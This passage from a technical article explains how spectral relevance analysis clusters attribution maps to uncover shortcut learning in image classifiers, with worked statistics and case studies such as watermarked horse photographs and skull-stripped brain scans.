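- K-means needs the number of clusters in advance. It assigns each point to the nearest of that many centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.
- Agglomerative clustering starts with every point as its own cluster and keeps merging the closest two, until it reaches a chosen number of clusters or a chosen distance.
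- DBSCAN needs a radius and a minimum number of points. It joins up points in regions where enough neighbours fall within the radius, and labels isolated points as noise.
- HDBSCAN considers a whole range of radii and keeps the clusters that persist over much of it. Its main setting is the smallest number of points that can count as a cluster.

These differences matter most when one group is much larger than another. Suppose 490 photographs are spread evenly between 0 and 4 along one coordinate of the embedding, and ten photographs with a rare shortcut sit at 6. K-means tries to minimise the sum of squared distances from points to their cluster centres. That sum is about 653 if the ten form their own cluster, but about 250 if the large group is cut at 2 and the ten join the nearer half. With two clusters, k-means would therefore split the large group and hide the shortcut.

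Agglomerative clustering with Ward's rule has the same weakness, because it chooses the merge that increases that sum the least. DBSCAN with a radius of 0.5 and a minimum of five points would find the correct groups, because the space between 4 and 6 is empty. But with a minimum of 15, it would treat the ten photographs as noise. HDBSCAN has a similar problem if its minimum cluster size is larger than the rarest group, and an analyst looking for an unknown confounder doesn't know how large that group is.

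Delzer and Bender tried all four algorithms and found that they almost never produced usable labels, though DBSCAN occasionally did. In one class of the Squares dataset, 490 images had one background brightness and ten had the other. K-means, agglomerative clustering and HDBSCAN matched this division poorly, while clusters the researchers marked by hand on a plot matched it almost perfectly. The researchers suggest that the algorithms may have done poorly because the groups differed so much in size.

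The comparison somewhat favours marking by hand, because the researchers knew which confounder to look for. They also judged the labels by how well they matched that confounder, so an algorithm that correctly isolated some other feature would have counted as a failure. Still, the result is a strong reason not to accept the first k-means labels when a shortcut may be rare.

More balanced groups are easier to tell apart. Delzer and Bender also analysed a dataset of handwritten digits in which half of the zeros were red, and the plot showed two distinct clusters, one for classification by colour and one for classification by shape.

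Anders and colleagues tested automatic clustering on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained pairs of classifiers, one on the original images and one on a version in which half the images of one class had a small grey square in the corner. The second classifier did consistently worse when the square appeared on the other class instead, so it had learned to use the square. They then clustered the maps with HDBSCAN and measured how well a flat boundary could separate the clusters. In some of the ten class pairs, the clusters were considerably easier to separate for the classifiers trained with the square, but this difference was less consistent than the drop in accuracy.

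This result moderately supports automatic clustering. The artefact was always in the same place and appeared in half of the class's images, which makes it much easier to detect than one that appears in ten images out of 500. The separability score also doesn't show whether the clusters matched the split between images with and without the square.

### Marking clusters by hand on a plot

To mark clusters by hand, the analyst needs a picture, and a spectral embedding usually has too many coordinates to draw. Two methods for reducing them to a plane are t-SNE and UMAP. T-SNE starts by turning distances into neighbour probabilities. If $y_i$ is the position of sample $i$ before plotting, the probability that it would pick sample $j$ as its neighbour is

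$$p_{j \mid i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{l \neq i} \exp(-\lVert y_i - y_l \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

It then arranges points on the plane so that probabilities calculated from their positions match these as closely as possible. The main setting is the perplexity, roughly the effective number of neighbours for each point. UMAP builds a weighted graph of neighbours and lays it out on the plane. Its corresponding setting is the number of neighbours.

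Delzer and Bender got their best results with a perplexity between 10 and 70 for t-SNE and between 5 and 60 neighbours for UMAP. Within these ranges, groups that were clearly apart in one method's plot were usually apart in the other's. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a perplexity of 7, but they ran t-SNE on distances taken from the graph instead of on the spectral embedding, so their value is not directly comparable with Delzer and Bender's range.

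The UMAP and t-SNE pictures differed in ways that could change how many clusters an analyst reports. UMAP tended to draw sharper boundaries between groups, but also to split the majority group into several pieces. The t-SNE pictures were smoother, and often arranged the samples gradually by the value of the confounder. In Squares, where background brightness varies continuously, a gradual arrangement is arguably more faithful. An analyst who didn't know about the brightness could easily mistake each UMAP fragment for a separate strategy. Delzer and Bender recommend looking at several pictures together, since neither method was better throughout.

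The area a group covers in a t-SNE plot does not measure how varied its maps are. t-SNE adjusts the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each sample to reach the chosen perplexity, so the width grows in sparse regions and shrinks in dense ones. A tight group and a loose group can therefore cover similar areas in the plot. UMAP makes a similar adjustment.

The distances between islands are also unreliable. Two samples that are fairly different and two that are extremely different can both have neighbour probabilities close to zero, so t-SNE may not place the second pair further apart. A cluster of rulers can therefore appear next to a cluster of plant labels and far from a cluster of plain leaves even if the classifier doesn't treat rulers more like plant labels than like leaves. To compare clusters, the analyst should use the maps themselves to calculate the average distance within each cluster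 and between clusters.

The 2019 plots carry even less information about distance. Lapuschkin and colleagues converted each link into a distance of $1/(w_{ij} + \varepsilon)$, with a small $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, every linked pair has a distance of 0.99 and every unlinked pair has a distance of 100, regardless of how similar the maps are. They also coloured the points by their spectral clusters and found that the colours matched the islands well. The clusters and the islands both came from the same matrix $W$, so this agreement is not independent evidence that the clusters are real.

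### Checking that a cluster is stable

Delzer and Bender doubt that a practitioner who didn't know the confounder could reproduce their clusters. What such a practitioner can do is check whether a cluster survives changes that should not matter much. The main ones to vary are these:

- The number of neighbours, $k$. If the default is 6, the analyst might also try 4, 10 and 15. A larger $k$ adds links between groups, so a rare cluster may merge with the rest for that reason alone.
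- The number of eigenvectors, $m$. With too few, the embedding may leave out a group. Delzer and Bender suggest that a low number may isolate one dominant confounder but fail to capture a more complex one. With too many, the embedding also includes differences within groups. In the six-photograph graph with one joining link, the list (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3, and it separates photographs 1 and 2 even though both have rulers.
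- The random seed. K-means usually starts from random centres, and t-SNE and UMAP also involve chance. If only the seed changes and the clusters change with it, the problem lies in these last steps and not in the graph.
- The sample. The analyst can repeat the whole procedure on random subsets of, say, 80 percent of the maps. Much smaller subsets are unfair to rare groups. A 50 percent subset of 500 maps keeps about five of a group of ten, and each of those five has only four fellow members to link to. With $k$ at about 6, all of them must have links outside the group.

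Runs should be compared by cluster membership rather than by coordinates, because two equivalent runs can have quite different coordinates. An eigenvector is still an eigenvector if all its signs are flipped, and when several eigenvalues are equal, many different sets of eigenvectors are valid.

One measure of agreement is the Rand index, the share of all pairs of samples on which two runs agree, either by putting both samples in the same cluster or by putting them in different ones. It is misleading when groups are very unequal. Suppose one run separates ten maps from the other 490, and a second run puts all 500 in one cluster. They agree on 96 percent of pairs, although the second run has missed the rare group completely. The adjusted Rand index corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

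$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - E[\text{RI}]}{1 - E[\text{RI}]}$$

Here RI is the Rand index, and $E[\text{RI}]$ is its expected value when samples are assigned to clusters at random with the cluster sizes held fixed. Identical clusterings score 1, and the two runs in the example score 0.

An analyst can check how closely a single suspicious cluster matches between two runs by dividing the number of samples in both versions of the cluster by the number in either. If each run finds a cluster of ten samples and eight are the same, the result is 8/12, or 0.67. If the runs used different subsets of the data, the calculation should include only samples that were in both subsets. The same measure works for clusters marked by hand, if a second person marks the plot without seeing the first person's boundaries.

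A stable cluster is more likely to reflect a pattern in the maps than an accident of the settings. The pattern may still be harmless, or a by-product of how the analyst prepared the maps. Instability is weaker evidence against a cluster, because a real shortcut with only a few examples can easily lose its cluster when some of those examples are removed.

### Software for the analysis

Anders and colleagues provide three open-source packages that cover the work from attribution to inspection. Several of them also developed SpRAy.

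Zennit computes the attribution maps for networks written with the PyTorch library. Users can assign a different LRP rule to each type of layer. Zennit can also temporarily rewrite parts of a network that LRP handles badly. For example, it can merge batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations, into neighbouring layers.

CoRelAy runs the clustering. It provides components for preprocessing, distances, graph weights, Laplacians and embeddings, which the analyst connects in a pipeline. The example from Anders and colleagues uses eight eigenvalues, runs k-means with every number of clusters from 2 to 20, and draws a t-SNE plot. CoRelAy can store the result of each step, so the analyst can change the final clustering without recomputing the graph, and stability checks need much less computation. For the theory, CoRelAy's *Bibliography* lists von Luxburg's tutorial, which also supplied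 the 2019 settings.

ViRelAy displays the samples in a web browser as points on a plane, coloured by cluster, next to a plot of the eigenvalues. The analyst can switch between embeddings and clusterings, select a set of points, and see the original images, their heatmaps, or the heatmaps laid over the images. The analyst can also export a selection for a colleague to open. Delzer and Bender used ViRelAy to mark their clusters by hand. When Anders and colleagues repeated the horse analysis with all three packages, they found the t-SNE plot of the spectral embedding most informative and looked for outlying clusters there.

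## Choosing which clusters to inspect and describing what they share

SpRAy can produce more clusters than anyone has time to inspect. The standard version of ImageNet, a photograph collection widely used to train image classifiers, has 1,000 classes, so even four clusters per class would mean 4,000 clusters. The analyst has to decide which classes to examine first, and then describe each cluster without settling on an explanation too early.

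### Ranking classes by their eigenvalues

The eigenvalues provide a rough ranking. When maps form loosely joined groups, eigenvalues after the first are close to zero, so an unusually small $\lambda_2$ suggests that some maps stand apart from the rest of their class. If $\lambda_3$ is small too, the maps probably fall into at least three such groups.

Lapuschkin and colleagues computed the five smallest eigenvalues for each of their 20 classes and sorted the classes by $\lambda_2$. In most classes, $\lambda_2$ was well above zero and the next eigenvalues rose in roughly equal steps, as they do for a single connected cloud of points. For the Fisher vector model, the horse class had the smallest $\lambda_2$, followed by boats and then, after a noticeable gap, cars. For the neural network's maps of the same photographs, the horse class ranked only sixth.

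An analyst who followed the test scores would have started with birds and dogs instead. The scores were average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images of a class above all others. The two models scored almost equally on horses (80.5 and 81.6 percent) and fairly closely on boats (70.9 and 77.2), but they differed far more on birds (45.9 and 80.8) and dogs (42.3 and 76.2).

The horse result mainly serves as a check on the ranking, because the researchers had already found the source tag by reading heatmaps. The neural network's aeroplane class is better evidence that the ranking can reveal unknown shortcuts. Large gaps between that class's smallest eigenvalues led the team to the padding shortcut, which they had missed when inspecting results manually.

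### Ranking classes by how well their clusters separate

A person can compare 20 rows of eigenvalues by eye, but not 1,000. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders and colleagues replaced this visual comparison with a single score per class, based on Fisher discriminant analysis. That method finds directions in which clusters are far apart relative to the spread within each cluster.

Let $x_i$ be the spectral embedding of sample $i$, $\mu_k$ the mean of cluster $c_k$, and $\mu$ the mean of all samples. For a clustering $C^K$ with $K$ clusters, the scatter within clusters and the scatter between them are

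$$S^{(w)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{x_i \in c_k} (x_i - \mu_k)(x_i - \mu_k)^\top, \qquad S^{(b)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\mu_k - \mu)(\mu_k - \mu)^\top$$

Fisher discriminant analysis finds the directions $v$ that maximise

$$\frac{v^\top S^{(b)} v}{v^\top S^{(w)} v}$$

and the value it reaches gives the separability $R(C^K)$. To avoid depending on one choice of $K$, the team averaged over a set $\mathbb{K}$ of clusterings:

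$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|} \sum_{C^K \in \mathbb{K}} R(C^K)$$

Suppose that, along a single coordinate, one cluster has samples at 1, 2 and 3 and another at 7, 8 and 9. The cluster means are 2 and 8, and the overall mean is 5. The between-cluster scatter is 9 + 9 = 18, the within-cluster scatter is 2 + 2 = 4, and the ratio is 4.5. If the samples are instead at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and an algorithm splits them in the middle, the ratio is 4.5/4, or about 1.1. These evenly spaced points get a positive score even though they have no clusters, so $\tau$ is useful for comparing classes but has no natural threshold.

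Anders and colleagues first tried the score on handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they coloured 20 percent of that digit's training images, trained a separate network, and tested it on digits that were all coloured. The maps had high separability in six of the ten classes. In five of those, accuracy fell from 98 or 99 percent on clean digits to below 30 percent on coloured ones, so these networks had learned to use the colour. In the sixth, the digit 1, colour had much less effect on the predictions. For the digit 8, the score was close to zero even though the network often mistook coloured digits for an 8.

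On ImageNet they ranked all 1,000 classes for VGG16, a standard image network, then checked by hand for possible shortcuts in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, $\tau$ was good at separating classes with a suspected shortcut from classes without one. In the other two sets its performance was close to chance, which the team attributes to the small number of classes with suspected shortcuts in those sets.

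The evidence is weaker than the team suggests in calling a large $\tau$ an excellent indicator. The ranking did not work on the random set, which is the fairest test because it covers the whole range of scores. The "ground truth" was also the researchers' own judgement of what should count as a shortcut. The experiment gives a good reason to inspect the highest-scoring classes first, but it does not justify skipping the others.

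### What the ranking uncovered

Several of the ImageNet clusters had an obvious common feature:

| Class | What the images in the cluster shared |
|---|---|
| Laptop | The same computer-drawn lid, from the same angle on a white background, with different pictures printed on it |
| Garbage truck | A watermark in the bottom left corner |
| Carton | Two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the centre and one in Latin letters at the bottom right |
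| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
| Stole | Mannequins, with high relevance on their heads |

The Latin-letter watermark also appeared in other classes, so it may have helped the network identify cartons less than its place in the table suggests.

A class can have a high score for a harmless reason. To see which clusters produced the score, the team divided a class into 32 clusters and recomputed the score with each one left out in turn. The clusters whose removal lowered the score most stood out most. For swimming trunks, the top two clusters were good pictures of swimming trunks, and the team found no artefact in them. The third consisted of bare male torsos, which often appear with swimming trunks but which a classifier should not use to identify them. An analyst who inspected only the most separable cluster would have missed the torsos.

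The choice of layer also affected how well the clusters separated. The laptop and mountain bike clusters separated best in the input maps, where a fixed border or outline is easy to pick out. The swimming trunks clusters separated best at an internal layer, which is consistent with torsos varying in position and pose.

The same article includes a case from ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. Coloured plasters appear beside some moles in its largest class, melanocytic nevus, and in no other class. These moles are benign, so a classifier that relies on the plaster could misclassify a cancer as benign. Anders and colleagues treated the plasters as a known fault of the dataset and used them to test a correction, so SpRAy did not discover them. The rulers and microscope circles in melanoma images, which Pahde and colleagues grouped using SpRAy, are better examples of what clustering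 can reveal in skin images.

### The horse photographs

The horse case began with PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Researchers had used it as a benchmark for years, apparently without noticing that about a fifth of its horse pictures had a source tag at the bottom, usually on the left. The tag was printed by the online archive of horse photographs that those pictures came from.

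The Fisher vector model could easily use the tag because it divides each picture into eight overlapping areas (the whole picture, three strips and four quarters) and describes each area with its own set of numbers. The linear classifier can then give a large weight to a pattern in one corner and ignore the same pattern elsewhere. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that this design, together with a small and uniform training set, encouraged the shortcut. Their neural network relied mainly on the animals. It had first been trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, which includes the classes "zebra" and "sorrel" (a chestnut horse).

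The relevance maps of the Fisher vector model fell into four clusters:

- pictures in which the model responded to a horse and rider
- pictures in portrait format, in which it responded to the source tag
- pictures in landscape format, in which it responded to the source tag
- pictures in which it responded to wooden hurdles and other parts of a riding competition

Removing the tag from a horse picture weakened the prediction, and adding it to a car picture made the model predict "horse", so the two tag clusters do reflect something the model used, but it is the same shortcut in both. An analyst who counted clusters would report two shortcuts, and one who corrected only the portrait cluster would leave the shortcut in place for landscape pictures.

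One cluster can also contain more than one suspicious feature. In ImageNet's stole class, Anders and colleagues found pictures with rounded corners, but all of them also showed the same person in the same blue stole. An analyst cannot tell from the cluster alone whether the network used the corners, the person or that particular stole. The fourth horse cluster also combines hurdles with other competition scenery. Clusters and confounders do not correspond one to one, so the analyst should record each feature in a cluster separately and then check which clusters share it.

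### A shortcut that fills the main cluster

Boats came second in the eigenvalue ranking for the Fisher vector model. Beside the main group of relevance maps, the plot had one or two small, weakly connected groups, which included many correctly recognised boats with very similar maps. The relevance lay on the water below and around the boats. Boats often had negative relevance where they covered the water, and so did a person standing in front of it. Given a picture of a shipwreck on dry land, the Fisher vector model produced strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane", while the neural network still responded to the outline of the wreck.

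To measure this dependence on background, the team used the rectangles that annotators had drawn around the objects. They took only pixels with positive relevance and divided the average relevance outside the rectangle by the average inside:

$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_\text{out}|} \sum_{q \in P_\text{out}} R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_\text{in}|} \sum_{p \in P_\text{in}} R_p}$$

This $\mu$ is unrelated to the means in the separability score. If the outside pixels average 3 and the inside pixels average 2, $\mu$ is 1.5, and the background pixels contribute more on average. The Fisher vector model had much higher values than the neural network in most classes, and boats were an extreme case. The ratio does not distinguish water from sky, but an analyst can compute it for each cluster as a quick sign of which ones depend on surroundings.

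Unlike the source tag, water affected the model's response in almost all of the boat pictures. The small clusters drew attention to the class, but the model's reliance on water was common in the main cluster too. Analysts should therefore inspect the largest cluster in a class as carefully as the outlying ones.

### A routine for describing a cluster

People who have noticed a ruler in three pictures tend to see one in the fourth. A fixed order of inspection helps to limit this bias. The steps below assume a cluster of 40 diseased-leaf photographs from the plant clinic, in a class of 500.

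1. Average the maps in the cluster, and subtract the average for the rest of the class. The difference shows where the cluster is unusual. An average can mislead if the cluster is mixed. Half the maps with a ruler at bottom left and half with one at bottom right give an average with two faint rulers, which is not a picture of any photograph. The analyst should also bring the maps to the same shape first, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they averaged maps by class.

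2. Look at the most central samples. These are the photographs whose maps have the smallest average distance to the other maps in the cluster. It is better to calculate this from the maps than to pick points from the middle of an island in a t-SNE or UMAP plot, where distances are unreliable. The original image, its heatmap and the classifier's answer should be side by side, since a cluster may turn out to consist mostly of errors.

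3. Look at borderline members, the photographs in the cluster with the most links to samples outside it. They show how far the common feature can fade before a map leaves the cluster. In the graph of six leaves, photograph 3 was such a case, because its ruler was partly out of the frame.

4. Look at the samples just outside, those with the most links into the cluster. Photograph 4 had no ruler but was linked to photograph 3. If it turns out to have a white plant label in the same corner, "ruler" is too narrow a description, and "pale object with a straight edge" may fit better.

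5. Write down what the cluster has in common before looking for confirmation. The description should be specific enough for a colleague to apply to a new photograph: "a pale, straight-edged object touching the lower left border", for example, and not "something in the corner". It should also state which samples would count against it.

The analyst can then check the description on samples that weren't used to write it. Ideally, a second person labels a shuffled mix of pictures from inside and outside the cluster without knowing which are which. The outside pictures are needed because a feature may be common everywhere. For example, if 36 of the 40 leaves in a cluster are green, but so are 414 of the other 460, then color doesn't distinguish the cluster, because 90 percent of the leaves are green in both sets. A ruler that appears with 36 of the 40 leaves and only 23 of the others does distinguish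 it, since the shares are 90 percent and 5 percent.

File information is also worth checking, because the source, date, camera and original dimensions of the images can explain a cluster when nothing in the pictures seems unusual. The dimensions alone would reveal the portrait and landscape clusters of horses, and the source would reveal the archive that supplied the tagged pictures. ViRelAy, a browser tool from Anders and colleagues, lets the analyst bookmark a selection and so keep the cluster's membership fixed while testing the description.

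### Clustering the raw images and a second model's maps

Repeating the procedure on the images themselves, and separately on a different classifier's relevance maps for the same images, helps narrow down where a cluster comes from. Lapuschkin and colleagues did both for the horse images, and the tag clusters appeared in neither run. The second run, which used a neural network's maps, arranged them mainly by whether a horse and rider dominated the foreground.

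The possible outcomes for a suspicious group are:

| Group appears in the raw images | Group appears in the second model's maps | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The first model responds to a feature that does not dominate the images and that the second model does not use in the same way |
| Yes | No | The images form a distinct subpopulation, and only the first model treats it differently |
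| No | Yes | Both models respond to an inconspicuous feature, or the way the analyst prepared the maps created the group |
| Yes | Yes | The images form a distinct subpopulation, which may or may not share a shortcut |

None of these readings is certain. Two models trained on the same photographs can learn the same shortcut, so a group that appears in both can still reflect one. So can a group that appears in the raw images. For example, photographs of aeroplanes against a clear sky grouped together, and some of them also formed a cluster in the neural network's maps, but that cluster formed because of the padding at the border.

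An apparent difference between two models can also come from the maps rather than the models. The Fisher vector maps, for example, were coarser and came from different propagation rules. A cleaner comparison would use two networks of the same design, with the same rules and layer, trained on different data, though it would still not show that either network was right.

### What a cluster may turn out to be

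After the inspection, most clusters will fit one or more of the following descriptions:

- A valid sub-strategy. The classifier recognises different forms of the same thing by different features, as with the two leading clusters of swimming trunks.
- A shortcut. The samples share a feature that predicts the label but should not decide it, such as the source tag.
- A subpopulation. The samples differ from the rest, and their maps differ for that reason alone. Close-up photographs of leaves would have relevance spread across the frame even if the classifier looked for the same spots in every picture.
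- A preprocessing trace. Cropping, padding or resizing has left a pattern in the images or the maps.
- A by-product of the clustering. K-means will divide an even cloud into as many parts as the analyst requests, and UMAP may break up a large group.

A cluster can fit more than one description. The aeroplane padding was a preprocessing trace that had become a shortcut, and the laptop lids were a subpopulation of near-copies that Anders and colleagues also considered a shortcut. Deciding whether a strategy is valid often requires knowledge of the subject, and a study of brain scans shows how hard the decision can be.

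### Brain outlines and Alzheimer's disease

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, investigated whether classifiers used the outline created by skull-stripping instead of changes in the brain tissue. Skull-stripping is a common preprocessing step that removes everything outside the brain from a scan and leaves the brain on a blank background, which creates a sharp outline that the original scan does not have.

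They took 990 magnetic resonance images from 159 patients and 990 from 201 people without the disease, matched for age and sex. All the scans came from one large research database, and each person's scans all went into the same set (training, validation or test). The team prepared eight versions of the images, four with the skull and four without. In each group of four, one version kept the normal grey levels and three were binarised, meaning every point brighter than a threshold became white and the rest black. The thresholds were percentages of the typical brightness of white matter. Binarising removes the contrast between grey and white matter but preserves shapes.

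For each version they trained the same small three-dimensional network up to 30 times, with ten different data splits and three random starts. The mean accuracies were, in percent:

| Version of the image | With skull | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Grey levels | 71 | 82 |
| Binarised at 13.75 percent | 63 | 78 |
| Binarised at 27.5 percent | 73 | 80 |
| Binarised at 41.25 percent | 78 | 82 |

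Removing the skull raised accuracy by about 11 points on the ordinary scans. Then also removing the grey levels made little difference. Fewer than 10 percent of the statistical comparisons with the ordinary skull-stripped scans were significant after correction, so shape was enough to reach nearly the same accuracy.

The team then made LRP maps with α = 1 and β = 0, so the maps contain only positive evidence. Relevance lay mostly along the tissue boundary. The maps for the three binarised, stripped versions correlated at 0.51 to 0.58 with those for the ordinary stripped scans, compared with 0.08 to 0.23 for the versions that kept the skull. Tinauer and colleagues also ran spectral clustering on the maps to study similar features and misclassified scans, but they based their main argument on the accuracies and these map comparisons.

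The researchers conclude that skull-stripping induced a shortcut. The results support the claim that the networks relied heavily on shape and that stripping changed which shapes they used. It is less clear that the outline is a shortcut, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and doctors already use brain volume as a marker. A network that detects shrinkage from the outline may be using a real sign of the disease, though not the tissue changes that the researchers hoped it would find. The correlations were also only moderate, so the grey-level network may use some information that the binarised ones could not.

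The study's design is at least as useful to an analyst using SpRAy as its conclusion. Every scan in the stripped set had an artificial outline, so the outline may not have separated any group of maps from the rest. Training on several versions of the same images can expose a preprocessing trace shared by every image in one version, which clustering the maps from that version alone might miss.

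## Checking clusters against a known confounder

After writing down what the images in a cluster seem to share, an analyst measures how well the cluster matches that feature. This is possible for a known confounder because somebody has already labelled at least some of the images for it. The analyst can then compare how the clusters and the labels divide those images.

### Counting matches within one class

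Delzer and Bender made this comparison for their smile classifier, whose photographs all have a watermark in the corner. Of the 500 unsmiling faces, 490 have a faint watermark and 10 have a bold one. The researchers used SpRAy to look for the bold ones and marked a cluster of 30 faces. Their published percentages imply these counts:

| | Bold watermark | Faint watermark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
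| In the cluster | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Outside the cluster | 4 | 466 | 470 |
| Total | 10 | 490 | 500 |

Precision is the share of faces in the cluster that have the feature, here 6 of 30, or 20 percent. Recall is the share of faces with the feature that are in the cluster, here 6 of 10, or 60 percent. Accuracy is the share of all 500 faces that either have the feature and are in the cluster or lack it and are outside the cluster, here (6 + 466)/500, or 94.4 percent.

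The high accuracy means little here, because labeling all 500 watermarks faint without running an analysis would be 98 percent accurate. Precision and recall are much more informative when a group is this rare. Recall is still uncertain because it depends on only ten images. A 95 percent confidence interval for 6 out of 10 runs from 31 to 83 percent.

Often only some of the images have labels. Labelling the whole cluster is enough to calculate precision, but recall also depends on the images outside it. Suppose the analyst labelled the 30 faces in the cluster and a random 100 of the other 470. The sample would have a 38 percent chance of missing all four bold watermarks outside the cluster, and recall would then appear to be 100 percent.

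### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa compares the accuracy with what chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed accuracy and $p_e$ is the accuracy to expect if cluster membership had nothing to do with the watermark. The cluster holds 6 percent of the faces and 2 percent of the watermarks are bold, so

$$p_e = 0.06 \times 0.02 + 0.94 \times 0.98 = 0.9224$$

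and kappa is (0.944 − 0.9224)/(1 − 0.9224), or about 0.28. A perfect match scores 1, and calling every watermark faint scores 0.

The analyst should compare the clusters with the watermark labels inside one class, because mixing the classes can produce a high kappa even when the clusters reflect only the class. In the full set of 1,000 faces, 98 percent of the smiling ones have a bold watermark and 98 percent of the unsmiling ones have a faint one. A clustering that only separated smiling from unsmiling faces would therefore match the watermark labels with a kappa of 0.96.

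With a kappa of 0.28, the cluster is a poor set of labels, since four out of five would be wrong. It is much more useful as a lead, because a person looking through its 30 faces would have a fair chance of noticing the watermark. Bold watermarks are ten times as common in the cluster as in the whole class, and a random set of 30 faces would contain six or more of them only about once in 200,000 draws. That probability makes the result look stronger than it is, however, because the researchers knew which watermarks were bold when they chose their settings.

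### Measures for several clusters

Kappa requires the analyst to decide which cluster stands for which label. The adjusted Rand index avoids this step because it compares pairs of images. For the watermark table, the index is 0.26, close to kappa.

Its weakness is that large clusters contain most of the pairs. *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (2026) warns that, with unbalanced sizes, the index mainly reflects agreement on the biggest clusters. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) therefore recommends it when the reference groups are large and equal in size, and recommends adjusted mutual information when they are unbalanced and some are small. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much an image's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its label. One common adjusted form is

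$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - E[I]}{\frac{1}{2}(H_C + H_L) - E[I]}$$

where $E[I]$ is the value expected by chance, and $H_C$ and $H_L$ are the entropies of the clusters and the labels, a measure of how evenly each divides the images.

The choice can reverse the ranking of two clusterings. Suppose a second clustering puts all ten faces with bold watermarks in their own cluster but splits the other 490 faces in half, as an analyst might do after seeing a fragmented UMAP plot.

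| Clustering of the 500 faces | Adjusted Rand index | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 30 faces, including 6 of the 10 bold watermarks, and the rest together | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| All 10 bold watermarks alone, and the rest in two halves | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The second clustering is much more useful for finding the shortcut, yet its adjusted Rand index is lower. Adjusted mutual information correctly ranks it higher, but its score is only 0.22 even though it contains a cluster with perfect precision and recall. An analyst interested in a rare group should report precision and recall for each suspicious cluster and treat any overall score as a supplement.

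*Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) notes that the Rand index expected by chance depends on an assumption about how random clusterings arise, and *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) works out several alternatives. The usual assumption keeps the cluster sizes fixed. If every division of the 500 faces into two clusters were equally likely instead, most random divisions would be nearly even and the expected index would be about 0.5. The cluster of 30 would then score 0.79 instead of 0.26. Fixed sizes are the safer assumption for rare groups, because otherwise a clustering gets credit simply for having clusters of unequal size.

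### Planting a confounder as a positive control

If no cluster matches a natural confounder, the analyst cannot easily tell whether the clustering failed or the classifier never used the feature. A planted confounder helps separate these explanations. The analyst adds an artificial feature to some images of one class in a copy of the data and trains a new network on that copy. The analyst then adds the feature to images of other classes to check whether the network has learned it. If it has, the analyst runs SpRAy as usual and compares the clusters with the planted labels, which are complete and certain.

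Anders and colleagues used a control of this kind, a set of coloured digits, to test their separability score. For each network, they added a colour to a fifth of one digit's images. Analysts often sum relevance over the three colour channels, but they did not, because the artefact was itself a colour. They linked each relevance map to four neighbours, kept two eigenvectors, and divided the maps into two clusters with agglomerative clustering.

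The maps formed a crescent in every class. In the five classes where the network had clearly learned the colour and separability was high (0, 3, 6, 7 and 9), the coloured and white images lay at opposite ends of the crescent. For 2 and 4, the networks had barely learned the colour, so there was little for the clustering to find. SpRAy exposed the colour in five of the six networks that clearly relied on it. It missed the colour for digit 8, which shows that even a conspicuous artefact can go undetected.

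An unrealistic control can make detection look much easier than it is. Anders and colleagues demonstrated this with two copies of the CIFAR-10 photographs. In one, they added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplanes. In the other, they added the patch to a tenth of all images and changed the labels of those images to "aeroplane", which is known as a backdoor attack. They then applied Spectral Signatures, an existing method for finding outliers in a network's activations.

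The measure of success was the probability that a randomly chosen patched image would get a higher outlier score than an unpatched one. This was 1.0 for the backdoor and barely above 0.5, which is chance level, for the patch on real aeroplanes. Only the patch identifies a relabelled frog as an aeroplane, so the network must respond strongly to it. On a real aeroplane the patch adds little, because the network can also use the wings and tail. The experiment did not test SpRAy, but its results are a good reason to plant an artefact without changing any labels.

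Even a well-designed control provides little evidence of how often SpRAy finds natural confounders. The colour was identical in every affected digit, appeared in 20 percent of the class, and had no connection with the digit's shape. Rulers in a plant clinic would vary in angle and size, might be partly out of the frame, and might appear mostly in one staff member's close-ups. The control also uses a newly trained network, which may not rely on the same features as the original. Success therefore shows only that the procedure can detect an artefact of that kind at that frequency. A rarer, fainter or more variable planted artefact would make the test harder.

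### Five datasets in nine versions

Delzer and Bender provide the most detailed comparison of SpRAy clusters with known confounders. They mainly wanted to compare methods of correcting a biased classifier, most of which need a confounder label for each image. Since such labels rarely exist, they also tested whether SpRAy could supply them. The results were poor, but hostility to the method is unlikely to explain this, since they work at the same university as several of SpRAy's developers.

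| Dataset | Task | Confounder (label 0 / label 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright square | Background brightness (bright / dark) |
| CelebA Smiling | Unsmiling or smiling face | Watermark (faint / bold) |
| CelebA Blond | Other or blond hair | Gender (female / male) |
| Camelyon17 | Healthy or cancerous tissue | Hospital, visible as a colour tint |
| Follicles | Primordial or growing ovarian follicle | Follicle size (small / large) |

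The first four datasets each had two versions, each with 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, the four groups had 490, 10, 10 and 490 images, so the first class mostly had confounder label 0 and the second mostly had label 1. In the asymmetric version, the groups had 250, 250, 490 and 10 images, so only one group was rare.

The Follicles dataset was too small to resample this way, so the researchers used it unchanged. Growing follicles have extra layers of cells, which are the correct cue, but they also tend to be larger. This size bias is therefore natural, whereas the researchers created or strengthened the biases in the other datasets.

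They trained a separate ResNet-18, a common image network, from random weights on each of the nine versions. The SpRAy labels come from the clusters they marked by hand.

### How well the clusters matched

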